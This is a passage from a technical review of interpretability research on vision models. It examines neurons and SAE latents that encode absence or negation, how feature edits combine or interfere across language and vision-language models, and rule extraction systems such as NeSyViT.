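In the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random patches did. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels and neurons encode absences.

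This conclusion depends on a broad definition, which counts any channel whose activation is lowered by some pattern, whether or not the pattern has a name or the network uses it. The measurement also includes the pasted area. For the convolutional networks, it is an average over the whole image, so very low values inside the patch reduce it even if activations elsewhere stay the same. For the transformer, Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value of any patch vector, because the summary vector hardly reacted to the pasted patches. That lowest value may come from the pasted patch itself, which makes the transformer result the weakest of the three.

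The effect on the network's answers is a stricter test. For every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the answer in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing a different animal can change the answer by providing evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the least activating patches changed 8.2 per cent of answers and random ones 3.5 per cent. Suppression alone therefore affects the network's decisions, but most of the 84 per cent came from other evidence in the patches.

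Some of the patterns make sense as negation. In ResNet-50, channels that responded to features of one class were often suppressed by features of a closely related class. For example, one channel important for recognising border collies responded least to patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This is the "X and not Y" form again, and it would help distinguish similar breeds. The evidence is a set of examples, though, and Hesse and colleagues chose three similar patches out of eight for each illustration. The full sets showed that the channels encoded the absence of several different things.

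### A NOT in a formula is not suppression

Formula searches also produce NOTs, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Hesse and colleagues object that such a NOT shows only that the neuron's active region doesn't overlap with the excluded concept in the dataset, not that the concept inhibits the neuron.

They tested this on the channels for which the search had found a NOT. In VGG19, these channels had an average activation of 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch showing the excluded concept. In ResNet-50, the average was 0.15 in both cases. So the excluded concepts inhibited the channels no more than random patches did. The formulas may still accurately describe where the neurons are active, but we can't infer from them what would happen if someone added the excluded concept to the image.

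### A bias that works through absence

Encoding the absence of something can matter even when a network has only two classes. In a well-known collection of skin photographs, many pictures of benign lesions show a colourful sticking plaster, and a network can learn to recognise the plaster instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this dataset in which every benign training image had a colourful patch and no malignant one did.

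A common remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the patch contributes to the "benign" score. This stops the network from reasoning "patch, therefore benign" but not "no patch, therefore malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised any contribution of the patch to the "malignant" score, including a negative one. The table shows the average accuracy of each version on new images:

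| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on "benign" only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The benefit of the second penalty is clearest in the right-hand column. With only the first penalty, the network recognised 17 per cent of malignant lesions that had a patch next to them, compared with 43 per cent with both. The same order held for a vision transformer, with accuracies of 16, 56 and 60 per cent when the patches were on malignant images.

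The second penalty reduced the bias without removing it. A network that ignored the patches would be equally accurate wherever they appeared, but the accuracy of the network trained with this penalty fell to 59 per cent when the patches were on malignant images. Hesse and colleagues base their claim that the method removed the bias on its 81 per cent accuracy on images without patches, which equals that of a network trained without them.

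### From neurons to latents

Hesse and colleagues tested neurons and channels, not SAE latents, but they extend their definition to any direction in activation space. A ReLU latent scores its input along such a direction, and its encoder weights can be negative, so it can encode an absence just as a neuron can. To look for such a latent, a researcher could rank patches by a latent's score before the ReLU, check whether the lowest-scoring ones share a concept, and add that concept to images on which the latent fires.

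A latent's final activation would be a misleading test for NOT in a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the SAE encodes the summary vector of a picture of a blue circle, and we add a red square to the picture. The latents for "red" and "square" may now displace a latent that was barely in the top k. Its activation falls to zero because we added something red, which fits the definition of encoded absence, even if its own score hasn't changed. Comparing the scores before and after the edit would show whether red lowered the latent's score or other latents merely rose above it.

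### The "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2

The main evidence of negation in a vision SAE comes from Fel and colleagues. They wanted to know which of their 32,000 latents mattered for recognising each ImageNet class. A linear classifier on DINOv2's vectors gives each class a weight vector w, and they calculated

importance of a latent = its average activation × (its decoder direction · w)

A latent is important for "rabbit" if it fires strongly and its direction raises the "rabbit" score. For many classes, the most important latents included one that fired on the object and another that fired almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts. They show one each for rabbits, foxes and cats, and each was among the three most important latents for its class.

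An Elsewhere latent can contribute to the classification because the classifier uses the average of all the patch vectors, along with the summary vector, so evidence for a rabbit counts equally whether it is in a grass patch or a rabbit patch. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence makes recognition more robust when part of the animal is hidden, though they present this benefit as likely, not measured.

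They describe the meaning of these latents as "not the object, but the object exists". For a patch p, this is

elsewhere(p) = NOT rabbit(p) AND ∃q rabbit(q)

where q can be any patch in the image. Such a latent behaves quite differently from a general "not rabbit" latent:

| Patch | "Rabbit" | "Rabbit elsewhere" | General "not rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a rabbit | fires | silent | silent |
| Beside a rabbit | silent | fires | fires |
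| In a picture without a rabbit | silent | silent | fires |

The last row shows how a sparse code can include an Elsewhere latent. The latent fires on many patches, but only in the small share of images that contain a rabbit. This also makes it useless for finding pictures without rabbits. A researcher who saw its activation map, named it "not rabbit" and pooled it over the image would select exactly the pictures that contain a rabbit.

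### Negation or evidence stored in the background

Fel and colleagues used two kinds of intervention to argue against the simplest alternative explanation, that an Elsewhere latent detects background, such as the grass on which people photograph rabbits. When they removed the rabbit from the image, the latent stopped firing, although the background was still there. They also used RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect. They made 8,000 masked versions of each image and, for each spot, averaged the latent's activation over the versions in which that spot was visible. The average was highest for spots on the animal, not in the background where the latent fired.

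These results are good evidence for the second half of the formula, that the latent depends on a rabbit being somewhere in the image. They don't test the first half, that the rabbit's own patches suppress the latent. That claim is based on where the latent fires, and other mechanisms could produce the same map. Fel and colleagues mention one, "distributed off-object evidence". Attention may copy the information that the image contains a rabbit to patches that have little else to represent.

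Competition between latents could also produce the gap. Only about eight latents are active on a patch, and a patch on the rabbit may activate latents for fur, ears, eyes and the animal itself. These could displace a latent that means "there is a rabbit in this image", which would face less competition on plain grass. The latent would then be inactive on the rabbit without representing "not here".

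To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could read the latent's score on the rabbit's patches before the SAE selects which latents fire. A high score would point to competition. A low score would rule it out but wouldn't show that the rabbit had lowered the score. To test that, the researcher could paste a second rabbit over a patch of grass where the latent was firing, then repeat the test on the same patch with an equally detailed object of another kind. If the rabbit suppresses the latent, the score should fall more with the rabbit than with the other object.

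Other latents also fire on patches away from the ones that cause them to fire, without any sign of negation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* traced the activation of latents in CLIP back to the image patches responsible for it. One latent, which the paper names "Despair", fired only when an image contained both spilled pills and a frowning face, but its highest activation was on a patch of bare floor. To check the tracing method, the researchers added patches to a blank image in order of importance. Adding the traced patches restored a latent's activation much faster than adding the patches where it fired most strongly.

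They also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Up to layer 8, very few latents fired in a different place from what caused them to fire, and all of these fired only on the summary vector. In layer 22, about 14 per cent fired away from their cause. Firing off the object is therefore fairly common in late layers of a vision transformer, and the location of a latent's activation is poor evidence for a NOT. The Elsewhere latents are unusual because they fire on almost the whole image except the object, which a few scattered activations would not explain.

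### The word "not" in CLIP's text encoder

Separate research has found that models such as CLIP mostly don't understand negation in captions. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), models had to choose the correct description of an image from four options. The best of the five main CLIP models was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct answer described what was in the image, but only 3 per cent when it described what was not. Larger models did no better. The text vectors for "a dog" and "no dog" were often nearly the same.

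One likely cause is the training data, because people seldom write captions about what a picture lacks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found a negation word in only 0.70 per cent of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M. Many of those captions had nothing to do with the image, such as a promise that the cook would not fail, which accompanied a picture of ribs. Park and colleagues then trained CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 image-caption pairs with accurate negations and left the image encoder unchanged. On a test of judging whether captions correctly describe an object as present or absent, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 80.2 per cent.

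The text encoder does represent the word "not", at least in some layers. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish captions from their negated versions. At the fourth layer, the classifiers were at least 99 per cent accurate in all three CLIP models. They did better in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Shifting the text vectors along the direction the classifiers found improved image search. For short negated queries, the share of top results that matched the query rose from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent, as judged by the largest of three evaluation models.

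Two other methods also use early layers of the text encoder. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) fine-tunes the front layers, while *Not Just What's There* (2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and combines the output of the first three layers with that of the last. PeakPatch (Lu, Chen and Chaterji, 2026) corrects CLIP's scores with a small network that takes intermediate representations as input. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports 63.2 per cent for PeakPatch and 6.6 per cent for ordinary CLIP on questions whose correct answer contains only a negation.

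Pokhrel and colleagues' own method computes the NOT outside the encoders. To score "no chair", it measures the evidence e for a chair in the image and reflects it around a reference value c:

score for "no chair" = 2c − e

Strong evidence for a chair gives "no chair" a low score. Scoring negation this way raised accuracy on the same kind of question from 6.8 to 68.1 per cent, or to 84.5 per cent when the method could also compare the objects mentioned in the competing answers. The approach is much like reading "not red" from a weak "red" latent, and it has the same weakness. A small or hidden chair also produces little evidence, so "no chair" can score high when a chair is present.

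None of this establishes what the latents of an image encoder represent. CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so it never processes the word "not". Park and colleagues improved CLIP's handling of negation without changing any image vectors, so an SAE trained on those vectors would have the same latents before and after. The success of Pokhrel and colleagues shows that the image vectors contain useful evidence about which objects are present, but it doesn't show that any direction in them represents an absence.

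Captions rarely contain negation, so training seldom rewards CLIP's image encoder for representing what is missing. That is a reason to expect few absence latents in CLIP, but it doesn't apply to DINOv2, which learned without captions, or to the ImageNet classifiers, where a channel that responds to what a dog lacks can help tell similar breeds apart.

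## What happens when features are edited or used together

Klotz and colleagues edited pictures and recorded how the latents changed. In steering, a researcher instead edits the latents and records the effect on the rest of the model. If "red" and "square" behave like separate terms, we should be able to predict the effect of editing both from the effects of editing each one alone.

### When two edits don't add up

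The interaction of two edits is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. For any score f that we read from the model's output, this works out as

interaction = f(both edits) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

In the made-up example from the first section, the "square" score was 0.1 before any edit. Raising "red" alone left it at 0.1, raising "square" alone increased it to 0.9, and raising both increased it to 0.3. The interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.6.

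A score for a single attribute should ideally have no interaction, because the other attribute is irrelevant to it. But a score for a compound attribute needs one. Here are four scores that a model could compute from the two latents:

| Score | Neither raised | "Red" raised | "Square" raised | Both raised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
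| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Because the decoder is linear, the changes from editing two features add exactly at the edited layer. Their effects on the model's output may not add, because attention, thresholds and normalisation in later layers can each make the effect of one edit depend on the other. If later layers computed only weighted sums plus constants, the edits would not interact.

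Normalisation can make two features interact even when their directions don't overlap. In simplified form, it divides a vector by its length. Suppose a starting vector and the directions "red" and "square" all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Adding "red" to the starting vector makes it √2 long, so after normalisation it contains 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 of "red". Adding "square" as well makes it √3 long, which reduces the amount of "red" to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. "Square" alone adds no red, so the interaction on the amount of red is 0.58 − 0.71 = −0.13.

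### Joint edits in language models

The most careful measurements come from language models. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) mainly studied Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one text position and removed different subsets of them without changing the rest of the activation vector. They recorded a score, such as the model's preference for a correct verb form over an incorrect one.

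Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384. They used 256 to estimate a separate effect for each latent, then predicted the other 128 by adding these effects. Their measure is

additivity residual = variation that the best sum of separate effects misses / total variation

A residual of zero means that the latents' separate effects add. For two latents, with all four combinations equally likely, the residual is 33 per cent for an exact AND or OR and 100 per cent for XOR. Adding the separate effects can therefore account for two thirds of the variation even when the model computes an exact AND.

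Across six tasks, including copying a name, choosing a pronoun and recalling a fact, the median residual at the main layers was between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent. Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996, so interactions were present but usually small.

The low residual is partly due to the SAE's latents. Ma and colleagues also divided the same 16-latent contribution along randomly rotated directions. The pieces had the same sum and spanned the same space, but the residual was higher than with the latents in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, it was 2.2 per cent with the latents and 12.0 per cent with the rotated directions.

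The results also suggest that edits are most predictable when they are small and made in late layers. The residual fell from the earliest to the latest sampled layer in eight of nine detailed comparisons, and for fact recall in Mistral it went from 26.6 to 5.5 per cent. The rotated directions showed a similar decline, so part of the reason is that an edit in a late layer passes through less nonlinear processing. Removing only half of each latent's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine tests.

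Steering was much less predictable than removal. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama, each for a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The residual for overall accuracy was 64 per cent, or 39 per cent with pairwise terms. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one added directions at fixed strengths instead of removing what was already there, and each later edit acted on activations that earlier edits had changed. It also measured accuracy, which changes only when one answer overtakes another, so interactions can appear even if the underlying scores add. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the residual.

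A researcher could apply the method directly to a vision SAE by removing the contributions of "red", "square" and other active latents from the patch vectors in every combination, then measuring the scores for each colour, each shape and each colour-shape pair.

### Joint edits in a vision-language model

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* reports a much less favourable result for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The SAE takes activations from layer 21 of the language part, not from the vision encoder, but the edits apply only to the positions that hold image patches.

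The SAE had 32,768 latents, of which 32 could fire at a time. The test images showed coloured shapes on a 4 × 4 grid, and the questions covered counting, position, patterns and combinations of attributes. One group of latents, the pattern set, responded more to questions about completing a pattern than to other questions. Another, the global set, responded more to complex reasoning than to plain captioning. The study scaled the activations of the pattern set alone, then of both sets together.

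| Edit on the test questions | Scale setting | Change in accuracy | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern set | 2.0 | +0.37 points | 11.4% |
| Both sets | 0.5 | −1.71 points | 14.9% |

The first edit changed about 69 of 600 answers, for a net gain of only about two correct ones. The joint edit reduced the number of correct answers by about ten. On four outside benchmarks, the joint edit lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 6.3 points, while the pattern edit raised it on three of the four. The joint edit also lowered accuracy in three other vision-language models.

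The study chose the two scale settings so that both edits changed the activation vectors by about the same amount. This rules out the simplest objection, that the joint edit was merely larger. But it creates another problem. By the study's formula, an edit adds

(scale − 1) × activation × decoder direction

for each chosen latent. A scale of 2.0 doubles the activation, whereas a scale of 0.5 halves it. The comparison would then be between strengthening one set and weakening two. Setting the pattern set to zero changed 57 per cent of answers, and setting both to zero changed 77 per cent, so we would expect weakening them to do some damage without any interference between the sets.

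The experiment may not have followed this formula. At layer 10, a scale of 1.0 lowered accuracy by 16 points, although under the formula it should change nothing. Perhaps the scale was defined differently in practice, or replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy. Either way, the study doesn't report the effect of editing the global set alone, so we can't calculate the interaction.

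The study attributes the result to the two sets pushing in opposing directions. Their average contributions had a cosine similarity of −0.33, and the study argues that they cancel each other and that normalisation then amplifies the remaining noise. However, the sum of two equal-length vectors with this similarity is only 18 per cent shorter than if they were perpendicular, which is far from complete cancellation.

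As a control, the joint edit was repeated with shuffled sets. This changed 14.7 per cent of answers, the same as the real edit on the training questions, and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points instead of 1.67. Much of the disturbance therefore didn't depend on which latents belonged to which set. As a remedy, the study proposes subtracting from the second edit whatever lies along the direction of the first, but it gives no results for this.

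This is good evidence that a joint edit can harm a model even when a similar-sized edit to one set doesn't, but weak evidence that two helpful edits interfere with each other. A clearer test would use the same scale for every edit and report results for editing neither set, each set alone, and both.

### Stacked edits and steering in image models

Other researchers have edited many latents at once with better results, though none of them measured an interaction. In an early example, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on 1.4 million CLIP image embeddings. Daujotas edited the latents, added back the reconstruction error and turned the result into a picture with the image generator Kandinsky 2.2.

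Users could change the time of day, transfer the subject of one photograph to another, or stack hundreds of edits. But Daujotas scored only single edits, applied to a standard template. In that test, a person judged that 88 per cent of 200 sampled latents clearly produced the intended change. Long stacks could produce coherent pictures, but we don't know how often each edit in a stack kept its effect. One user who had combined about 15 to 20 latents said that steering tended to push the generator out of distribution quickly, and that it worked badly there.

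Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested the effects of single latents more systematically. They set one latent to a high value on every patch of an image and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 concepts. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents, or 11 per cent, had a strong and specific effect. About 100 of them, including a "dragon" latent, moved all of the probability to one concept.

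Many other latents had little effect or raised hundreds of unrelated concepts. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these may work only together with others. That would be a positive interaction, as in the AND row of the first table, and raising such latents in pairs could reveal it.

They also switched off whole groups of latents. In one test, CLIP classified gender in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was a misleading cue. Switching off the latents that were more active for blond hair raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. The same method helped less on images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent.

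Joseph and colleagues switched off the largest group, 495 of 49,152 latents, to protect CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an object to fool the model. These latents responded to such writing or had similar decoder directions to those that did. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 per cent and from 54 to 79 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

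Removing hundreds of latents from a vision encoder can do little damage to its other abilities. But the latents removed together all belong to one attribute, such as "contains writing", so the experiment resembles joining the pieces of a divided attribute with OR. It doesn't test whether edits to two different attributes, such as colour and shape, combine.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* comes closer to that test, although it edits prompt embeddings (the numbers into which Stable Diffusion 3.5 converts a text prompt) rather than a vision model's activations. The prompt's wording stays the same. Each chosen concept, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" or "holding a coffee cup", has its own block of ten numbers in the auto-encoder's code. The block is zero when a prompt doesn't mention the concept, and otherwise has the same learned values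 in every prompt. A researcher can remove a concept by setting its block to zero, or replace one concept with another by also filling in the second concept's block.

The training set of about 1,500 prompts left out some combinations, such as a character with blond hair and blue eyes in certain settings. The researchers took a prompt for a brown-haired character in one of those settings, swapped the hair colour in the code and generated an image. They inspected just over 50 of these images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. They also chained edits, for instance by removing a gun, adding a coffee and then replacing the coffee with a cola.

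With no failures in 50 images, the true failure rate for this task is probably below about 6 per cent. But the paper notes that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. The edited hair colour was new to the setting, but blond hair and blue eyes could still have appeared together elsewhere in the training set. The result shows that deliberately separated concepts can recombine.

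### Rules over concept units

A system can also use latents or other concept units as conditions in an explicit rule, instead of adding edits together. In a comment on the 2024 work, Daujotas described a simple rule that bans one latent only when another is present, so that the generator doesn't show natural disasters together with certain subjects. The editing software applies the AND, so it doesn't depend on how the model combines the two latents. Daujotas said such rules could work pretty well but gave no measurements. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) applies logical rules to concept latents in language models.

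The most developed system for images is NeSyViT, which Padalkar and Gupta (2025) describe in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. It turns a vision transformer into a classifier that follows written rules:

1. Remove the transformer's final classification layer. In its place, put a sparse concept layer, which converts the CLS vector into a list of values between 0 and 1.
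2. Train with three penalties. One makes most of the values small. Another pushes each value z towards 0 or 1 by penalising −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z), which is largest at 0.5. The third uses class labels to make the lists similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.
3. Round every value to 0 or 1, so that each unit is either on or off.
4. Give these values and the class labels to FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions.
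5. Name the units by comparing the regions they respond to with objects that people have outlined in the images.

Padalkar and Gupta illustrate the form of the rules with birds:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)

FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, such as "X flies if X is a bird and nothing establishes that X is a penguin." It first looks for a condition that covers many of the examples it should and few that it shouldn't. If "bird" covers 90 animals that fly and 10 penguins, there are 0.11 false positives for every true positive, and the researcher sets the maximum ratio allowed. If the algorithm accepts the condition, it then treats the penguins as the examples to find and searches for a condition that covers them. It can repeat this to learn exceptions to the exceptions. Another setting is the minimum number of training examples a rule must cover, which prevents rules for a handful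 of odd images.

Under the rule, "not penguin" is true whenever the "penguin" unit is off, so if the unit stays off for a penguin, the rule predicts that the penguin flies.

NeSyViT's average classification accuracy was 5.14 per cent better than a standard vision transformer's, according to the paper's abstract, or 5.5 per cent better according to the journal version's introduction. The improvement is notable because earlier systems of this kind often lost accuracy. Padalkar and Gupta also describe the rule sets as concise. However, NeSyViT was trained with different penalties from the standard model, so the accuracy gain may not come from the rules. A fair comparison would give an ordinary classifier the same sparse units.

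An earlier system, NeSyFOLD, learned rules from convolutional networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives an example of a rule, which is that an image shows a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. NeSyFOLD builds its rules from the network's own filters and counts each filter as on or off according to a threshold. The number of rules depends on how sparse the filters are. Additional training that left only a few filters strongly active for each class often made the rule set more than 60 per cent smaller without reducing accuracy.

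For NeSyViT, Sawant and Krejčí give the rule that an image shows a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. By this rule alone, a beach would also count as a bathroom, so the rule makes sense only where few kinds of scene are possible. The order of the rules matters too, because the system checks them from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies. The third rule is therefore used only if neither of the first two applied, even though these conditions aren't written in it.

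These systems differ in how much their units depend on labels. Daujotas's latents came from an SAE trained without labels, while the supervised SAE uses a list of concepts fixed in advance. NeSyFOLD's filters come from a network trained to classify images, and NeSyViT uses the class labels again to shape its concept layer. That layer has the sparsity penalty used in SAEs, but it has no decoder and isn't trained to reconstruct the activation vector. NeSyViT's success therefore shows that people can build useful logical units on top of a vision transformer, but it is little evidence about whether an SAE would find such units in the original model.

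The labels could also make the rules look more informative than they are. Padalkar and Gupta's training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class. A unit named "refrigerator" might therefore detect kitchens instead, and the three conditions in "no refrigerator, no stove and no kitchen island" might all mean "not a kitchen".

### Why an accurate rule can still be wrong about the model

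*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a driving example to show how the names in a rule can be wrong while its answers are right. A network estimates whether a dashcam image shows a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. A fixed rule requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network gives a probability of 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

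Such systems usually learn only from the final decisions, because labelling every concept is expensive. Suppose the network swaps the two concepts, so the "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights and the "red light" unit to pedestrians. Since "A or B" means the same as "B or A", every decision stays correct, and nothing in the training data exposes the mistake. It would appear only if someone used the "pedestrian" unit for another purpose, such as sounding the horn.

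Checking the units against concept labels would solve this problem, but a rule with correct labels can still misdescribe the computation. Suppose a model recognises stop signs by adding a redness value to an octagon value and answering "stop sign" when the total exceeds 1.5. On images where both values are 0 or 1, the rule "red AND octagon" predicts every answer. But the model's score is just the sum of the two values, and the AND appears only at the final threshold. Enough extra redness could make up for a missing octagon and break the rule, as with the AND latent in the section on geometry.

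A model with a composed "red octagon" latent could give the same answers on those images too. If that latent alone determines the answer, switching off the separate "red" latent would leave the answer unchanged, whereas the rule predicts a "no". A rule fitted to an SAE's latents describes how those latents relate to the answers, but only edits can show whether the model uses them that way.

NeSyViT is a special case because its rules produce its answers. But the rules replace the original transformer's classification layer, so they don't explain how that layer classified images. They also don't explain how earlier layers compute the units the rules use.

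To test a rule such as "bird AND NOT penguin" on an unmodified model, we could start with images where the "bird" latent fires and the "penguin" latent doesn't. Raising "penguin" should remove the answer "flies". On images of penguins, lowering "penguin" while leaving "bird" active should produce that answer. Each test needs a control that changes an unrelated latent by the same amount, because the shuffled sets in Qwen3-VL changed about as many answers as the sets chosen for their meaning.
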